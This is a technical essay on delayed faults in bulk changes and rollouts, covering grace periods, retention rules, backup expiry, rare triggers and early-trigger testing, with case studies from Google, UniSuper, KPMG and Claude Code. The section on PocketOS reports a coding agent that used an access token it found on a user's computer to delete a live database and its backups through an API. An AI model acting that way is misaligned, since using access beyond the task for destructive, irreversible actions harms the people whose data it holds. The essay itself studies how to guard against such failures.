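Gmail, YouTube and every Google Workspace application that requires a login stopped working for signed-in users. Bergen and Grant (2020) report in *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system* that the outage also disrupted about 15% of requests to Google's cloud storage. GitLab, which hosts software projects, was affected more severely because nearly all of its storage requests were of the kind that failed. Its staff couldn't report the problem through Google's support system, which required a Google login.

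A few effects outlasted the repair. Under 1% of storage clients had uploads that began during the outage and could never finish, although the error code their software received meant it should keep trying.

The outage came 44 to 74 days after the October change, depending on the day in October. A bake of a few hours or days could not have caught the failure, but the error was visible much earlier. Squid's missing file produced no symptoms until log rotation, whereas Google's quota system showed zero usage from October onwards, which was obviously wrong for a service that handles every Google login. Anyone who had checked that number, and not just whether people could still sign in, could have found the problem weeks before the grace period ended.

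Two Google engineers, Falzone and Sloss, describe a similar failure in a 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association. They date it to 2021, but the details are so close that it may be the same event. Software that had received wrong usage figures calculated a quota far below what a critical service was using. It delayed the cut for several weeks to give people time to step in, but nobody received notice that a cut was pending, so nobody intervened.

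During a grace period like this, the service still runs on its old quota, so watching it can't show how it will behave under the new one, as a bake would. The delay helps only if someone with the authority to stop the change learns of it before it takes effect. A message telling the service's owners the old quota, the new quota and the date of the change would probably have been enough.

The warning a canary gives also depends on whether grace periods run from each account's change or end on a fixed date. Suppose the agent changes the 200 canary accounts on 2 March and the other 19,800 on 3 March, and each account has a 30-day grace period starting when it is changed. If the change is faulty, the canary accounts fail on 1 April and the rest on 2 April. The one-day bake was too short to reveal the fault before promotion, but the company still gets a day's warning, which may be enough to restore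 a saved billing field. If the grace period instead ends for everyone on 1 May, all the faulty accounts fail together and the company gets no warning.

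## Retention rules and deletions that happen later

A retention rule sets how long a company keeps a certain kind of data before a program deletes it. In the example of the 20,000 accounts, the agent shortened this period for the canary on 2 March, the nightly job first deleted data on 3 March, and the company could restore it until 2 April.

Services differ in the details, but a retention setting usually becomes a deletion in five steps:

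1. A person or an agent edits the rule.
2. A background job compares each item with the rule.
3. The job marks the items that are too old, and they disappear from normal use.
4. A holding period passes, during which an administrator can still bring the items back.
5. The system erases them.

A check right after the edit covers only the first step. Data can be recovered only during the holding period, and some services have no holding period unless the customer has turned it on.

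### From a setting to an erased file

Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, keeps files in containers called buckets. Customers can attach lifecycle rules to a bucket, such as one that deletes files 30 days after they were created. An edited rule may not take effect for up to 15 minutes, according to AWS's *Expiring objects*. S3 then runs the rules once a day and rounds each file's expiry to the following midnight UTC, as AWS's *Why isn't the lifecycle rule on my Amazon S3 bucket working* explains. It queues expired files and removes them later.

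When a file expires, S3 erases it permanently unless the bucket keeps old versions, in which case S3 only hides the file and an administrator can get it back. Customers can add another rule that erases old versions after a set number of days, which then becomes the recovery window. An agent told to cut storage costs might well shorten both this window and the time before files expire.

The first run after such an edit is usually the largest, because a new S3 rule also applies to files that already exist. Suppose a company has always kept files for a year and adds them at a steady rate. If an agent cuts the limit to 30 days, the first run will delete about 92% of the files.

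Taking away the agent's access won't stop a rule that is already in place. In S3, even a bucket policy that denies every action to everyone doesn't stop lifecycle deletions. But a request for a file's details returns its expiry date and the name of the rule responsible, so a program could list everything in the canary that is due to expire at midnight, and a person could review the list that afternoon.

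Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat service, deletes messages more slowly. According to Microsoft, a timer job that typically takes one to seven days to run moves expired messages to a hidden folder. They stay there for at least a day, and the job erases them on its next run, typically another one to seven days later. A rule to delete messages after one day can therefore take 16 days to erase them (1 + 7 + 1 + 7).

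Users stop seeing a message at about the time it enters the hidden folder, so they typically have two to eight days to notice the loss and get someone to act. An administrator can suspend erasure by placing a legal hold on the mailbox.

Files can be recovered for much longer than chats. In SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file services, expired items go to a recycle bin that only administrators can see, and the system erases them after 93 days, according to Microsoft's *Explain retention in SharePoint Online and OneDrive*. If an agent makes the same mistake in the rules for chats and files, the company might have a week to recover the chats and three months to recover the files.

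### How long the recovery window must be

A wrong deletion is repairable only if:

recovery window > detection delay + time needed to respond

Here, the window and the detection delay both start at the deletion, not the edit. If the edit came a week before the first deletion, the company has that extra week to detect the problem.

In the example, the window runs for 30 days from 3 March. Suppose a customer notices on 10 March that some records are missing, and the company takes two days to confirm the mistake and restore them. The total is nine days, so the company recovers everything. Now suppose nobody needs the records until the finance team prepares a quarterly report on 31 March. The detection delay is 28 days, and if the response takes three more, the total is 31 days and the records are gone. If the finance team had looked two days earlier, the company could have recovered them.

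Responders need only enough time to stop the remaining copies from expiring, either by placing a hold on them or by copying them elsewhere. This may take much less time than restoring everything.

In November 2020, the Home Office team that runs the UK's Police National Computer scheduled a deletion of old records for January. Parallel Parliament's *Police National Computer Debate* (2021) records that loading such a script weeks in advance was standard practice. The script contained an error, but the error had no visible effect until the script ran on 9 January, so the six-week wait did not test the script.

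The script wrongly deleted 112,697 people's records, according to the UK government's *Summary of Lessons Learned Report* (2021), and more than 26,000 DNA records disappeared from a connected database. After the first alert, the department mistakenly gave the all-clear. The team understood what had happened only on Monday, after the people who ran the fingerprint and DNA databases intervened.

The detection delay was thus about two days, but the planned restoration took 15 weeks. The restoration was possible because copies of all the records survived. In May, Malthouse (2021), the policing minister, told Parliament that staff had recovered every record. If the copies had expired after 93 days, as files in SharePoint's recycle bin do, the last of them would have been deleted before the restoration ended unless someone had suspended the expiry.

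The review recommended reassessing future-dated jobs every four weeks until they run. It also suggested automatically suspending any job that exceeds a set number of deletions. Such a limit would suit agents well because it works even when nobody anticipated the mistake.

Google's *Data Integrity* describes a delayed failure at Google Music, a former streaming service. A redesigned deletion program first ran on 6 February 2012 and removed records that pointed to users' audio files. Nothing looked wrong, so the engineers let the next stage delete the audio itself. On 6 March, 29 days after the first run, a user reported that some tracks were being skipped. The program had wrongly removed about 600,000 tracks belonging to 21,000 users.

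Google recovered 436,223 of these from backup tapes. The program had deleted the other 161,000 or so before anyone backed them up, so Google had no recovery window for them. Most were tracks that Google could supply again from its store. The rest were users' own uploads, and Google had to have the software on users' devices upload them again.

Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common recovery windows for deleted data. It reports that people notice most data problems within 60 days, so a longer window may not be worth having. That figure probably overstates how many losses a 60-day window would catch, since it can't include losses that nobody noticed. In a study of 19 of its data recoveries, Google found that the hardest cases involved slow corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks to months after the faulty software went live.

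Keeping deleted data for longer has drawbacks besides the cost of storage. Customers may have a legal right to have their data erased within a reasonable time, and shortening the retention period may have been the purpose of the change. According to InfoQ (2025), Netflix settled on 30 days for its deletion system and runs a separate job to validate the marked data before deleting anything.

### One employee out of 145,000

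A long window doesn't help if the data can't be restored. On Saturday 15 August 2020, someone in the IT department at the accounting firm KPMG tried to remove one user from a Teams retention policy. MSPoweruser reports that the edit instead applied the policy to everyone, and all 145,000 employees lost their personal chat histories. Microsoft told KPMG that it could not recover them. Channel messages and files shared in chats survived, according to *Teams Cautionary Tale*, a warning the University of Oxford wrote for its own staff.

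A backup would not have brought back the deleted Teams chats. *When a Teams Retention Policy Goes Bad and Data Disappears* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2020) explains that Teams keeps copies of chats in users' mailboxes for legal searches. A backup service could have restored those copies, but Microsoft offered no way to turn them back into chats, so in practice no amount of time would have been enough to undo the deletion.

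A canary wouldn't have helped either, because the person making the change thought it affected only one account. Counting the accounts covered by the policy would have revealed the mistake at once. Under the timings Microsoft gives today, someone who did this within a few hours could probably have corrected the policy before the timer job reached most mailboxes.

### Backups that expire

Backups have retention periods of their own, and these can be shorter than people assume. After a wrong deletion, the nightly backups continue to succeed, but each is a faithful copy of a database with the data missing. Only the copies from before the deletion are useful, and they expire one by one. For a given backup schedule:

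recovery window = how long each copy lasts − age of the newest good copy at the deletion

Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, offers three schedules. The table applies the formula to them, counting a month as 30 days.

| Schedule | How long each copy lasts | Recovery window after a deletion | Recent data missing from the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | 5 to 6 days | up to 1 day |
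| Weekly | 1 month | 23 to 30 days | up to 7 days |
| Monthly | 3 months | 60 to 90 days | up to 30 days |

If nobody noticed for a week that data was missing, a customer with only daily backups would lose it. If the finance team discovers on 31 March that records disappeared on 3 March, the weekly copy may no longer exist. The monthly copy will exist, but it could predate the deletion by 30 days. None of the daily, weekly or monthly copies would help with an audit the following February. Restoring an old copy also becomes harder as later changes build on the damaged data.

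Several live copies of a database don't replace backups. Google points out that when copies update each other automatically, a mistaken deletion will probably reach all of them before anyone can isolate it.

### A blank parameter at UniSuper

UniSuper is an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. In early 2023, Google staff set up one of its private clouds, a group of virtual machines and storage reserved for one customer. Because UniSuper had particular capacity needs, the staff used an internal tool instead of the normal process, and they left one parameter blank. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the system then gave the private cloud a fixed term of one year, a default that nobody knew about at the time.

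UniSuper's private cloud worked normally throughout its term. In May 2024, after the term ended, Google's system automatically deleted it. Google normally warns customers before carrying out a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper hadn't requested this one, so it received no warning. UniSuper's online services were inaccessible for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

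UniSuper kept duplicates in two locations to protect against outages. According to a joint statement with Google, published by UniSuper (2024) on 8 May, the deletion removed both, and backups held with another provider limited the loss of data. Google's later account differs somewhat. In it, the two locations were zones within one region, and backups in Google's own storage service in that region also survived. In both accounts, UniSuper recovered because it had backups outside the deleted private cloud.

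The failure of the pension fund's systems was easy to notice, but the private cloud had no usable recovery window of its own, and rebuilding it took days. If the backups had been part of the same subscription, the deletion could have removed them too.

No practical bake time would have caught the error, because the private cloud ran normally for a year. But the system had assigned it an end date, and a search for private clouds with end dates that no customer had requested could have found the error at any time. Google retired the internal tool in the last quarter of 2023, months before the deletion, but this did not remove the end date already set for UniSuper's private cloud. After the incident, Google manually reviewed all its customers' private clouds to make sure no others were at risk.

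### Disabling first, deleting last

Operators can often get most of the benefit of a deletion without deleting anything. When Microsoft was preparing to move its internal systems to the cloud nearly a decade ago, it didn't always know who owned a server. Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* describes how engineers switched off servers that seemed inactive and waited to see whether anyone complained. About 15% of all machines were unused. Staff needed some others for only a few days a month or at certain times of year, so a week without complaints was weak evidence that a server was unused.

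AWS has built a similar approach into its service for managing encryption keys. Deleting a key makes everything encrypted with it permanently unreadable, so the safe procedure has several stages:

1. The company disables the key. Every new attempt to use it fails, but an administrator can turn it back on.
2. The company waits through a full cycle of use and watches for errors.
3. The company schedules the deletion. AWS requires a wait of 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default, and the key stays unusable throughout.
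4. An alarm warns the company if anything tries to use the key during this wait, and an administrator can cancel the deletion.
5. When the wait ends, AWS erases the key.

The company has to set up the alarm itself. When a program tries to use a key that is awaiting deletion, AWS refuses and writes an error to a log. AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* shows how to count these errors and send an email after the first one. The email doesn't name the key, so someone has to look it up in the log.

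AWS's longest waiting period before deleting a key is too short to catch a quarterly job. If a job runs every 92 days and the company has checked 30 days of logs, the company needs to watch for another 62 days. It could disable the key for 62 days and then schedule the deletion with the minimum wait of seven days. Even if the job runs on the 62nd day, the company has a week to respond before the key is deleted.

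The same method works for the unused credentials in the example. A disabled credential is as useless to an attacker as a deleted one, so the company gets the security benefit immediately and can put off the deletion until the yearly export has run. It should still start with a canary, because disabling 20,000 accounts' credentials could break many customers' programs at once. If a program does break, the company can turn its credential back on in minutes, whereas a deleted credential may be impossible to restore.

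A key may still be in use even if its alarm never goes off. AWS gives the example of a virtual disk, which needs its key when someone attaches it to a server. The server's hardware then keeps a decrypted copy of the disk's own key, so the disk can run for months or years without contacting the key service. If the company deletes the key from that service in the meantime, it loses the data the next time it has to restart the server. AWS therefore advises checking for disks and snapshots that depend on a key, however long ago anyone last used it.

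The alarm also misses some uses of key pairs, in which a public key encrypts and a private key decrypts. People outside AWS can keep encrypting messages with the public key, unaware that nobody will be able to read them.

On 23 April 2026, AWS began recording in most of its regions when each key was last used. Customers can now block anyone from disabling or deleting a key that was used in, say, the past 365 days. The block would also stop an agent whose rule for finding unused keys was wrong. But until April 2027 the record will cover less than a year, so it could miss a key that a yearly job needs.

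### After an agent deleted a live database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that hosted its data with Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A single request deleted the storage volume that held both the database and its backups.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes the same kind of deletion from Railway's side, but doesn't name PocketOS. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account. It used the token to send the deletion request directly to Railway's API.

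People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway's staff already knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, a customer asked for help recovering data from before the evening of 13 April. An employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the website and that API deletions were permanent.

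The PocketOS incident led Railway to apply the 48-hour window to all deletions, including those made through the API, and to delay the deletion of backups. Railway also recovered the customer's data. It keeps separate disaster backups off-site, though the backups had at first appeared to be unavailable.

The new window protects a customer only if the agent can't bypass it. Google recommends designing storage systems so that developers unfamiliar with the code can't easily get around the recovery period, and the same advice applies to agents. An agent that tidies records needs permission to mark them for deletion but rarely to erase them.

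A 48-hour window is probably enough for a live database, because people notice within minutes when the database disappears. That window is less suitable for an archive. If an agent deletes a volume of old invoices at 18:00 on a Friday, the window closes at 18:00 on Sunday, before the finance team is back at work.

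## Faults that wait for use or an unusual input

Some faults appear on a date that someone can look up, such as the day of an invoice run or a certificate's expiry. Others appear only after a particular event, which could happen at any time, or never.

Suppose the agent correcting billing fields on the 20,000 accounts also emptied a field that the company uses only to pay refunds. Customers can still sign in and their invoices are right, so the fault appears only when someone asks for a refund. If one customer in 1,000 does so each day, a one-day bake of 200 accounts has an 18% chance of including a refund request, and a one-week bake has a 75% chance. Once the agent has changed all the accounts, about 20 refunds will fail every day.

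A larger canary shortens the wait for this kind of fault, because watching 2,000 accounts for one day gives a refund as many chances to occur as watching 200 accounts for ten days. It doesn't shorten the wait for a fault that appears only when everyone's invoice goes out on 1 April.

But waiting is useless if the trigger can't occur in the canary. Suppose the empty field matters only for customers who pay by bank transfer, and 100 of the 20,000 do. A random canary of 200 has a 37% chance of including none of them, in which case the fault won't appear however long the company watches.

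### Damage that builds up

Some faults appear only after a lot of use, even if none of that use is unusual. A program with a memory leak keeps taking memory without releasing it, and works normally until the memory runs out. If a server has 4 GB to spare and leaks 10 KB with each request, it will fail after about 400,000 requests. That takes about 11 hours at ten requests a second, or four and a half days at one request a second.

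Each release restarts the program and clears its memory, so a team that releases daily may not notice a memory leak until a holiday, when nobody has released anything for five days and few people are around to fix it.

Memory use is the right measure to watch here, not the number of errors. After an hour at ten requests a second, the program has lost 360 MB, or 9% of its spare memory, without an error. A graph of memory use would already show a steady climb.

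A canary may never fail if the problem is a shared resource filling up. Suppose each account the agent changes writes an extra 1 MB a day to a shared disk with 400 GB free. The 200 canary accounts would take more than five years to fill it, while all 20,000 would take 20 days. The company could catch the problem on the first day by measuring how much extra data the canary accounts write and multiplying by 100.

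### Clock time, requests or coverage

If a fault depends on use, hours may be the wrong unit for a bake. Brooker asks whether to measure a rollout's speed in clock time, requests or coverage (here, the range of situations the changed system has met), and he finds a problem with each.

A bake period measured in clock time is easy to promise and check, but an idle night adds hours to it while providing almost no evidence.

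Counting requests fixes that, and Amazon's pipelines can require a minimum number of requests as well as a minimum time. But people use systems differently at different times of day and year, so it matters which requests the operator counts. A canary could handle 10,000 sign-ins in a morning without a single refund. Brooker notes that choosing the right requests takes foresight that may not be possible.

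Coverage comes closest to what the operator wants to know. The bake would end once the canary had handled, say, a sign-in, an invoice, a refund and a closed account. Brooker objects that both requests and coverage are open-ended, which makes it hard to promise a date. The list also includes only situations somebody thought of. If nobody thought of customers who pay by bank transfer, the canary can complete the list without exposing a fault that affects them.

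An operator can combine the three by setting a minimum time, a minimum number of requests and a short list of events that must occur, such as a refund. If an event hasn't occurred by a set deadline, a person decides what to do about it. The operator then at least knows before promotion if no refunds occurred, in which case the absence of problems isn't evidence that refunds work.

### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

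In 2025, Google had an outage that a bake measured in either hours or requests would have missed. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page run by Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's full incident report.

A program called Service Control checks every request to Google Cloud's APIs, including whether the customer is within its quota. It runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a database there. On 29 May, Google added extra quota checks to Service Control and released them region by region. The new code contained a fault but would run only after a certain kind of policy change. Nobody made such a change during the rollout, so every region passed.

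At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields went into the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so the system copied the new policy to every region within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, ran the new code for the first time, and crashed. It restarted, read the same policy, and crashed again.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code had an emergency off switch, which they finished rolling out within 40 minutes. In the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database, and us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

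Google (2025) reports that the whole incident lasted three hours and affected more than 70 cloud products, as well as Gmail, Google Drive and other office services. One AI service did not fully recover until 18:18, according to Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025). ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the outage also affected companies that depend on Google, including OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare.

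The faulty code had been in place for up to 14 days. Service Control must have checked an enormous number of requests in that time, but none of them triggered the new code. Only coverage would have given a warning, by showing that the new check had never run on a real policy. Even running it on a real policy might not have exposed the fault, because a policy with all its fields filled in could have passed.

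A longer rollout might have limited the crash to fewer regions, though it wouldn't have revealed the fault any earlier. If the new code had reached only two or three regions by 12 June, only those regions would have crashed.

Google rolled out the code region by region, but the policy change that triggered the fault went everywhere in seconds with no canary. Google has since promised to spread such data in steps, with enough time between them to detect problems. It also promised to make Service Control let requests through if a check fails. Every change to critical programs is to go behind a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for one region or project at a time.

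According to Google's report, a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging, the test environment. That seems likely only if someone had also tried a policy there that would trigger the fault, since enabling code doesn't make it run. Later that year, Microsoft's Azure Front Door also had an outage caused by configuration data that had passed its staged checks.

An agent making a bulk change usually edits records that other people's programs will read later. If it leaves a field blank, it may trigger a fault in code that someone else released weeks earlier, though neither change would look dangerous by itself. It is also worth checking where the database copies records before treating 200 of them as a canary. If the database sends every edit to all regions within seconds, the canary limits how many records are wrong but not how many programs read them.

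A few unusual requests can also cause errors for other customers of a shared service. Google (2026) reports that a configuration change to the safety filter behind its Gemini models went wrong on "some specific requests". The filter lost capacity, and other customers received overload errors for nearly two hours. Google doesn't give the time of the change, so the fault may have appeared immediately or only when those requests arrived.

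### Claude Code's forgetful sessions

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a spring 2026 fault in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, that affected only sessions idle for more than an hour. People released the faulty change as part of the product, so this wasn't a bulk change by an agent.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to the model later. Anthropic also caches a processed copy of the conversation to avoid repeating work. If a session is idle for over an hour, that copy is gone, and the system must process the whole conversation again at the next message. In a Hacker News thread started by the user 6keZbCECT2uB, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said that in an extreme case, resuming a conversation of 900,000 tokens (fragments of words) could use up a significant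 part of a customer's allowance with one message.

The team had tried advising users on social media and showing a tip in the product. It then tested removing different parts of old conversations, and removing the reasoning worked best. On 26 March it released a change that was supposed to remove the reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session.

Because of a bug, Claude Code cleared old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost its reasoning for the current task too. It kept working with less and less record of why it was doing so. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The constant clearing also made the cache useless, which probably explains why some people used up their allowances faster than expected.

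The change got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff, who use the product every day. There were a few reasons:

- The fault needed an hour of idleness followed by several more turns. A test that opens a new session and finishes within the hour can't produce it.
- It came from the interaction of three systems, and the automated reviewer didn't have all the relevant code. When Anthropic later supplied that code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, though Opus 4.6 still didn't.
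- An unrelated experiment that ran only inside the company made the bug hard to reproduce.
- A separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

Some customers normally worked in sessions they had left idle, which Anthropic calls a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. Several people in the Hacker News thread also said they left sessions for hours or days.

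Two other changes made the complaints harder to interpret.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Old reasoning cleared on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic was already investigating complaints in early March, three weeks before the bug existed. When the bug arrived, reports of its symptoms mixed with existing complaints that Claude had become less intelligent, and for 12 days a user could have both problems at once. The third change came six days after the fix, so the complaints continued. Each change affected different users at different times, and the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Finding and confirming the cause of the bug took over a week.

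### Would a soak have caught it?

Anthropic responded by promising soak periods, a broader set of tests and gradual rollouts for any change that "could trade off against intelligence". It also said that more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public.

A soak among customers who work like Willison would have triggered the bug within hours, when somebody returned to an idle session. But a soak among Anthropic's staff could have run for weeks without exposing it, because their other experiments masked it.

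The change to shorter replies is direct evidence that time alone isn't enough to reveal a fault. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, found no regression and released it. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one test.

Even with real customers, a soak needs a metric that would reveal the fault. Claude Code didn't crash or return errors when it lost its reasoning, and complaints were a poor signal because there were already so many. Suppose one turn in five takes place in a session resumed after being idle, and the bug spoils 10% of those turns. Only 2% of all turns get worse, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. Measuring resumed sessions separately would show the full 10%.

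Cache misses were a clearer signal. A healthy session should miss the cache once after an idle hour and then use it again, but a faulty one kept missing it. If Anthropic had given the change to 5% of customers and compared cache misses in their resumed sessions with everyone else's, it would probably have found the bug in a day or two. The comparison would also have removed most of the confusion caused by the lower reasoning effort, which affected both groups.

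So a soak would probably have caught the fault with a control group and the right measurement, but probably not without them. It is less clear that the new promise would have applied, because the team saw the March change as a way to save time and tokens. Someone would have had to recognise that deleting the model's reasoning might also make its work worse.

Logs can show this sort of decline even without a control group. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, though that explanation doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

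Anthropic has since widened its checks. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu says that new features go first to staff and some early customers, and that the team adds the code behind each incident to the tests for its automated reviewer. Wu also says the tests of Claude's behaviour are "not 100% coverage". In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton estimates that the company's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and left the rest for later stages to find.

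The bug could have affected agents that make bulk changes, because an agent that edits 200 accounts and then waits two hours for the canary to bake leaves its session idle. Even if the March change had worked as intended, the agent would have resumed without most of its earlier reasoning, perhaps including why it had decided to leave certain accounts alone. With the bug, it would have kept losing its reasoning as it edited the other 19,800. The agent could avoid relying on its memory by saving the rule and its exceptions in a file before the bake starts.

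## Making delayed effects appear sooner

A bake catches a delayed fault only if the trigger occurs during it. One way to achieve this is to wait longer, and another is to make the trigger occur earlier, for example by running the 31 March report on 2 March.

In the example of the 20,000 accounts, most of the later dates have a substitute of this kind.

| Event | Due | What the company could do on 2 March |
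|---|---|---|
| A cached copy expires | 2 March, 11:00 | Clear the canary's cached copies |
| Nightly deletion | 3 March, 02:00 | List what the new rule would delete |
| Quarterly report | 31 March | Run the report by hand |
| Invoice run | 1 April | Preview the invoices or simulate the month |
| Grace period ends | 1 May | Run the suspension program on a test account, with its clock set forward |
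| Yearly export | January | Run the export by hand |
| Audit | February | Ask the finance team what last year's auditors wanted |

The substitute for the audit is the weakest, because the company can't make an auditor ask for a record early.

### Lowering a TTL before the change

For a DNS record, the operator can get most of the waiting done before the change, when every client still has good data. May First's *how to reduce DNS TTL values*, a guide from a web-hosting organisation, gives the order of work:

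1. Lower the TTL to, say, 300 seconds, and change nothing else.
2. Wait for the old TTL to run out, so that every cached copy carries the new one.
3. Make the real change.

If the old TTL was 24 hours, the whole job still takes a day, because the operator has to wait for copies with the old TTL to expire before making the change. After the change, every copy should expire within five minutes, so a 30-minute bake tests all of them, compared with about 2% under the old TTL. A rollback also takes effect within five minutes.

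Cloudflare recommends lowering TTLs 24 to 48 hours before a change, or earlier if any current TTL is longer than that. It also suggests lowering the separate value that sets how long resolvers cache the answer that a record doesn't exist, which is easy to forget. Cached answers of this kind contributed to an outage at Slack in 2021.

A short TTL exposes a mistake quickly, but somebody still has to notice it. On 25 February 2025, maintenance work at Microsoft removed a DNS record for the company's sign-in system that a configuration file wrongly listed as unused. The record had a five-minute TTL, so the failures built up over about five minutes. According to Microsoft (2025), engineers did not begin investigating until 36 minutes after the removal, partly because some monitors were misconfigured. A 30-minute bake would already have ended. With a 24-hour TTL, only about 2.5% of cached copies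 would have expired by the 36-minute mark.

Some cached copies outlive their TTL. Špaček (2023), in *DS and DNSKEY low TTL experiments*, calls the TTL "supposedly an upper bound" and cites an internet standard that lets resolvers serve expired data, as well as research on resolvers that violate TTLs. An operator also can't lower a TTL that someone else controls, such as the 24-hour TTL that the .com registry sets for DS records.

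Low TTLs also mean more look-ups. A busy resolver that fetched a record once a day will fetch it 288 times a day if the TTL is 300 seconds. *Stop using ridiculously low DNS TTLs* (2019), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, argues that avoiding needless queries is the best way to keep DNS fast. The operator should therefore raise the TTL again after the bake.

An operator can often clear the copies directly from a cache inside the company, but clearing them all at once can cause an outage. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a planned deployment in Sweden on 29 September 2026 that cleared a service's caches at the busiest time of day. Two other defects also made most look-ups bypass the cache. Traffic to the system behind the cache rose to about 20 times the normal level, and customers of Azure's AI services had errors for almost six hours. Clearing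 only the copies that belong to 200 canary accounts avoids most of this risk.

### Running jobs and renewals early

Running a scheduled job by hand is often the simplest test. If the agent removed the credential that the quarterly report uses, running the report on 2 March would reveal the problem within minutes, rather than at the scheduled run on 31 March. The run would have only two months of data, but that is enough to test the sign-in.

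If an engineer starts the report manually from their own account, it may use the engineer's credentials and pass despite the missing credential. The test should start the job the same way the scheduler does, with the same account and settings.

Many jobs also have effects that nobody wants early. Running the invoice job on 2 March would bill 200 customers a month early, so the company would have to stop it at the draft stage, leaving the final steps untested. Some jobs process everything since their last run, so an extra run changes what the next one does.

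The company also has to know that the job exists in order to run it by hand. If nobody remembers the yearly export, disabling the credential before deleting it is the better protection.

Certificate renewal suits this method well because renewing early does little harm. If Bazel's team had tried to renew the certificate right after removing the DNS record, the renewal would probably have failed that day, 57 days before the certificate expired.

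Because an early renewal doesn't show whether the timer works, the operator can give the canary a short-lived test certificate. If the certificate lasts six days and the job renews it two thirds of the way through, the first renewal is due after four days, compared with 60 days for a 90-day certificate. The test certificate has to cover the same names as the real one, since one bad name stopped Bazel's renewal.

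A test certificate's lifetime can be too short. According to a reply on Microsoft's support forum, a renewed certificate can take up to 72 hours to reach every server of Azure Front Door, Microsoft's network for delivering websites. With a delay that long, a six-day certificate renewed with 48 hours left could expire on some servers even though the renewal worked. If renewal happens with a third of the lifetime left, the certificate would need to last more than nine days to leave more than 72 hours.

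### Previewing a deletion

A preview lists what a retention rule would delete, without deleting anything. Since the preview only reads data, the company can run it on all 20,000 accounts at once, without a canary. If the rule is wrong for only 20 accounts, a random canary of 200 would probably include none of them, but the full list will include all 20.

Somebody still has to find those 20 in a list that may contain millions of items. Somebody can spot a large mistake from the totals alone, such as a rule that was meant to remove a few old files but would remove 92% of all files. For smaller mistakes, the company could sort accounts by the share of their data that the rule would delete and review those at the top. A program could also flag anything that somebody opened in the past month.

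The preview is reliable only if it selects items the same way the real deletion does. If one program writes the preview and another does the deleting, the preview won't show a bug in the second program. It is safer for the deletion program to save its list, wait for approval, and then delete only items on that list. This also prevents it from deleting items that became eligible after the review.

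A preview doesn't show who will need the data. The list may match the rule exactly and still include records that auditors will ask for next February.

### Choosing accounts with early billing dates

If billing dates are spread over the month, the choice of canary accounts affects how soon the first invoice arrives. For n accounts with random dates over 30 days:

expected wait for the first invoice = 30/(n + 1) days

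The n dates divide the 30 days into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, and the first gap is the wait. The average wait is 15 days with one account, three days with nine, and under four hours with 200, assuming invoices go out around the clock.

The first wrong invoice takes longer to appear. If the agent's rule is wrong for ten of the 200 accounts, the expected wait until one of those ten is invoiced is 30/11 days, or about 2.7. The company can shorten this wait by choosing the 200 accounts with the nearest invoice dates. About 667 of the 20,000 accounts are due each day, so the next 200 all fall due within about seven hours. If ten of them are wrong, the first wrong invoice should appear after about 40 minutes on average.

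These accounts also leave the least time to correct a mistake before the customer receives the invoice, so it makes sense to hold their drafts for review.

The same approach works for other triggers. A canary could include some accounts with a certificate due for renewal, some that pay by bank transfer and some whose yearly renewal falls this week. It would no longer be a random sample, so its failure rate wouldn't be a good estimate for all 20,000 accounts, but that matters little for finding a fault. The method doesn't help if a company bills everyone on 1 April, because no account reaches its billing date before the others.

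### Moving the clock forward

Stripe used to have no good way to test a renewal quickly. Stripe's *Test clocks* explains that developers created subscriptions with unusually short cycles or ten-second trials and waited for them to end. The article calls this "a shaky foundation" because the test setup differs from the real one. For example, Stripe's *Test your Billing integration* notes that a very short trial can end before the background process that sends trial-ending notices detects it.

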